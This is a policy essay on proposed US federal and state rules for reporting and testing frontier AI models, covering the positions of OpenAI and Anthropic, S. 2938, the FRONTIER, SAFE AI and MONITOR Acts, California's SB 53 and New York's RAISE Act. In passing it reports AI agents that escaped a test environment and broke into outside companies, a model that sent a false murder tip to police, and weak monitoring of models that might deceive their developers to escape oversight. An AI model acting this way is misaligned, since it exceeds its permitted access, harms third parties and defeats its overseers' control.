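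The incidents of 2026 support both sides. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, as Rozen reports. No federal reporting duty required either disclosure. But the companies also decided when to investigate and when to disclose what they found. In July, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, who learned of it only about two months later and called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune. A reporting duty has no effect until the company discovers an incident, as with the false visa applications, so a law meant to ensure earlier notice would also have to require monitoring.

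Another test of voluntary disclosure came in October, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It found the evidence on safeguards much less convincing, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

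METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the best single piece of evidence for confidential reporting, because it shows that a skilled reader of the unpublished material can reach a different judgment from someone who reads only the published report. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see the examples, but no federal rule would have stopped a company with worse material from refusing.

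### OpenAI's three positions

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take that licence away. His proposal went well beyond the reporting duty that Biden imposed five months later.

By March 2025, OpenAI wanted a much lighter arrangement. In a submission to the White House, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, proposed a partnership between AI companies and the federal government. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules*, companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and those that worked with the AI Safety Institute could receive protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. In effect, OpenAI was offering information about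 its models in exchange for relief from state law. Two months earlier, Trump had ended the federal duty to provide such information with nothing in return. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) observed that the top AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and competition with China.

OpenAI changed course again on 9 September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI which speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and urged Congress to legislate before it adjourned. OpenAI asked for common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, mandatory monitoring for misaligned behavior, and clear rules on reporting incidents. These requirements would apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. That month, OpenAI also backed a federal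 proposal for mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

OpenAI does not explicitly ask for a rule requiring developers to send test results to the government, though common testing rules might include one. It wants developers to give prompt written notice to any organization whose systems their models break into. It also supports federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents" but was still working out which ones. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, also listed mandatory alignment tests before deployment among OpenAI's requests to Congress, but in Lehane's text that test is a safeguard OpenAI had adopted for its own model Astra.

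Stanciuc remarked that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and each of OpenAI's positions suited its circumstances. In 2025, it faced a wave of state bills and a president who disliked regulation. By September 2026, its agent had broken into another company, and states had begun to legislate anyway. But the facts had also changed. Lehane wrote that, because of a recent jump in capabilities, OpenAI was now supporting some California bills it had not endorsed before. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety requirements* (2026) described the announcement in the context of the summer's incidents. Congress should not count on the position lasting, whichever motive mattered more.

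### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's public position had been steadier. In March 2024, it argued for third-party testing of frontier models, and in July 2025 it proposed legally requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and test summaries. It had also accepted the BIS reporting rule in principle while asking for a lighter version. So its allies in AI safety were surprised in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress.

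Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would require independent evaluators to assess frontier developers and their models periodically. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found one of the listed risks to be imminent would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Under that wording, an evaluator who found such a risk in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait until the end to report it.

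Commerce could seek to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Public accounts of the summer's break-ins don't suggest that any came close to this threshold.

Critics objected most to how hard it would be to use the blocking power. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that Commerce would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court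 to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would make it harder than under existing law to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

The evaluators also drew criticism because they could certify themselves and Commerce could never set standards for them. Bullock, who had favored the 2024 BIS rule, predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This matters for reporting because, as Mowshowitz noted, an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Hashim did credit the draft with good provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

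Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces at length. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's policy framework written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to become law. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He defended a meaningful legal standard for blocking as a guard against abuse, but agreed that it must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He said Anthropic would also revise the preemption language to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

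Anthropic's worry about abuse is understandable, since the government had recently forced it to suspend a model, apparently without a clear legal process. Mowshowitz answered that a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take the model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards. Both positions would give the courts a role and replace the ad hoc power used in 2026, but they differ on whether the model stays available while the court decides.

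## State laws and federal bills that would make reporting mandatory

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2023, before Biden signed his order, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a short framework for mandatory oversight. An independent body would have licensed companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. To get a license, a company would have needed programs for testing models before release and for reporting adverse incidents.

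The bill they introduced on 29 September 2025 dropped the licence requirement. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would set up a testing program in the Energy Department, which has staff and buildings cleared for secret work because it oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Any developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, would have to take part and give the department whatever material it needed, including code, training data, model weights, the software that runs the model, and details of the model's training and architecture.

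The list does not include a developer's own test results, though the department could request them as information about the model. With the weights, the department could run new tests itself, so it would need the developer's results less than BIS did under Biden's order, which did not require developers to hand over weights.

The department would keep its tests classified. Red teams with the skills of sophisticated attackers would try to defeat each model's safeguards, and outside assessors would carry out blind evaluations where feasible. The tests are meant to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", such as a loss of control, an attack on critical infrastructure, or scheming, in which a model deceives its operators. Each developer would receive a report on its model. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight,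 including recommendations on licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Accounts of the bill differ on whether a model must pass these tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says developers would have to submit models for government testing before putting them on the market, which sounds like an approval requirement. The Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) describes a duty to submit product information before deployment. The bill's text supports the weaker reading. Section 4(b) bars a developer from deploying a model unless the developer complies with section 4(a), which requires only that it take part and provide what the department requests. Because the bill sets no passing score, a developer that cooperated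 could release a model that failed every test. A developer that refused to cooperate would owe at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

Officials who disliked a result could still delay a release by asking more questions. The bill does not limit how much they can ask for or how long they can take, and a developer that has not answered a request is arguably out of compliance.

The drafting is open to several objections. The definition of a loss of control includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so it would technically cover a chatbot that ignores a request for a short answer. The bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, so a small firm that adapted a large open-weight model would have to join the program. The 2024 BIS rule would usually have exempted such a firm. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new threshold, but it would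 take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. That process is slow, and the threshold may become outdated quickly.

Security is a harder problem. Trade associations complained in 2024 that BIS wanted to receive notices by email. S. 2938 could put the weights of every leading American model in the hands of one department, and those would be a far more valuable target for foreign intelligence services than the notices. The department's experience protecting nuclear secrets partly addresses this risk. The program must also develop options for superintelligence that include "potential nationalization", which is likely to concern opponents of government control.

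A year later, the bill had still not received a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders in September 2026 asking for one. The senators cited the summer's break-ins by AI agents and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

### The bills of 2026

In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It included a voluntary federal testing program and rules for frontier developers. Seven weeks later, they introduced the frontier provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors.

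Under the July bill, larger developers would have more duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards (short documents describing a model's abilities and limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, and incident reports sent to an under secretary of Commerce.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the developer could then seek a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Penalties could reach $10 million a day for each violation. Anthropic's own draft bill would instead require Commerce to persuade a court before blocking anything. Under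 the July bill, no federal official could use any other law to restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which would make it harder for the government to repeat its ad hoc suspension of an Anthropic model.

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service.

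| | Who tests | What reaches the government | Power to block release | State law | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Code, data, weights and other material on request | Only if the developer does not take part | No preemption clause | Introduced September 2025; no floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Independent auditors | Incident reports | Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk | Bars new state duties on frontier catastrophic risk | H.R. 9925, pending in House committee |
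| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | Yes, for dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws standing | Put forward by Trahan without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | Approval needed before release | Leaves stronger laws standing | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government's own test results; incident reports | Yes, including emergency halts | Leaves stronger laws standing | Discussion draft |

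Every proposal in the table would give officials more in at least one respect than Biden's order, which had required developers to send in test results. Most of the proposals' sponsors want testing that does not depend on the developer.

They disagree about who should do the testing instead. Andrew Freedman, who heads the advocacy group Fathom, endorsed the July bill in a statement that Capitol Releases published. He argued that technology moves too fast for fixed rules, so the government should rely on a competitive market of private verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes. But if developers choose the verifiers, competition may reward leniency, which is also the objection to the evaluators in Anthropic's draft.

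The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiqued another framework that relied on private assessors. It suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier laboratories. It also cautioned that a testing requirement binds developers only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up with releases. CAISI could not place evaluators in every leading company for long on its 2026 budget, so the SAFE AI Act, which depends most on government testers, would need a large increase in funding to work.

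The SAFE AI Act is also the most ambitious bill in other ways. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Apart from the emergency powers, most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, companies would not have to meet most of its requirements until September 2028.

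### What the states already require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in Congress, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The operations count includes fine-tuning and other later training, which BIS had left unclear in 2024.

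These developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

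The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The false visa applications of 2026 almost certainly would not have qualified, and the summer's break-ins probably would not have either.

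New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. But its reporting deadline is shorter than California's, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the law, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed with SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus in such state bills, centred on having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

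Neither California nor New York requires developers to file their full test results. A company could publish a paragraph concluding that its model gave novices little help with biological weapons, and California's emergency office would have no right under SB 53 to see the data behind it. The law does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the company a reason to be careful, but METR's review of Anthropic's unpublished evidence shows how much a summary can leave out. The reports also go to state offices, and California may share incident reports with the federal government but does not have to.

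### The fight over preemption

Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws before any of these three existed. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a budget bill. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote it to make compliance a condition of certain broadband subsidies. The committee was trying to satisfy the Byrd rule, which keeps most non-budget matters out of bills that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

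By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt failed too. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order by itself cannot override a state statute.

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the Great American AI Act would have imposed federal safety duties in exchange for preempting state laws. The preemption would have lasted three years and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, focused on state laws regulating the development of AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good as written.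 The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a non-starter.

The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause to cover only new state duties concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI. By December, none of the three leading bills preempted stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Maloy of Utah, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

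Obernolte argues that a single national rule would give developers clarity and avoid a patchwork of state laws. This argument is partly sound. A developer that discovers an incident may have to report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, under two different definitions of an incident, while a federal agency that could compare it with classified intelligence receives no report. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, and a state emergency office is poorly placed to judge whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent.

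But the patchwork of state laws is still small. California and New York chose similar thresholds, so they regulate mostly the same few rich companies, which can write one framework and adjust it for each state. Fifty conflicting laws would be a burden, and a federal rule could reasonably limit state duties once it was working. Preempting state laws earlier is risky because, as the Institute for Security and Technology warned, it could remove them before federal rules exist. If the SAFE AI Act preempted state law from the day it passed, for example, developers could spend 18 months free of most state and federal duties. A federal minimum that leaves state laws in place avoids this gap, though it means some duplicated paperwork.

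### Support and opposition in Washington

Most AI safety and consumer groups want that floor. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Encode AI and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September asking for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Consumer Reports signed the letter. So did the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, which suggests that concern about AI extends beyond the usual advocates of technology regulation. The signatories called voluntary transparency progress but said it reached "only as far as tech companies will allow".

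A bill that combines standards, audits and blocking powers demands much more than a reporting duty. It may be politically wise, because the incidents of 2026 gave Congress an unusual reason to act. But it also gives opponents more to object to, and a lawmaker who would accept confidential reporting may not accept the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic both favored federal legislation by then, so company opposition was no longer the main obstacle to a modest bill.

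The main obstacle in September was the Republican leadership. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules, and signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation.

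Trump went further than Johnson. In a social media post that Solender quoted, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and warned that the rules AI leaders were asking for could bankrupt them. He also said that China planned to do nothing to hold AI back. The comparison with China is a serious argument against a licensing system that delays every release by months, but a weak one against requiring developers to send existing test results to a federal office, which need not delay anything.

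The public favors AI regulation in general. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. That distrust matters for reporting because a voluntary system relies on those leaders to disclose bad news. But "guardrails" could mean anything from a voluntary standard to a ban, so the 91 percent figure does not measure support for mandatory reports or tests.

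Any bill that Congress has not passed before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the new Congress, which should at least make committee hearings and floor votes easier to get. A bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override a veto.
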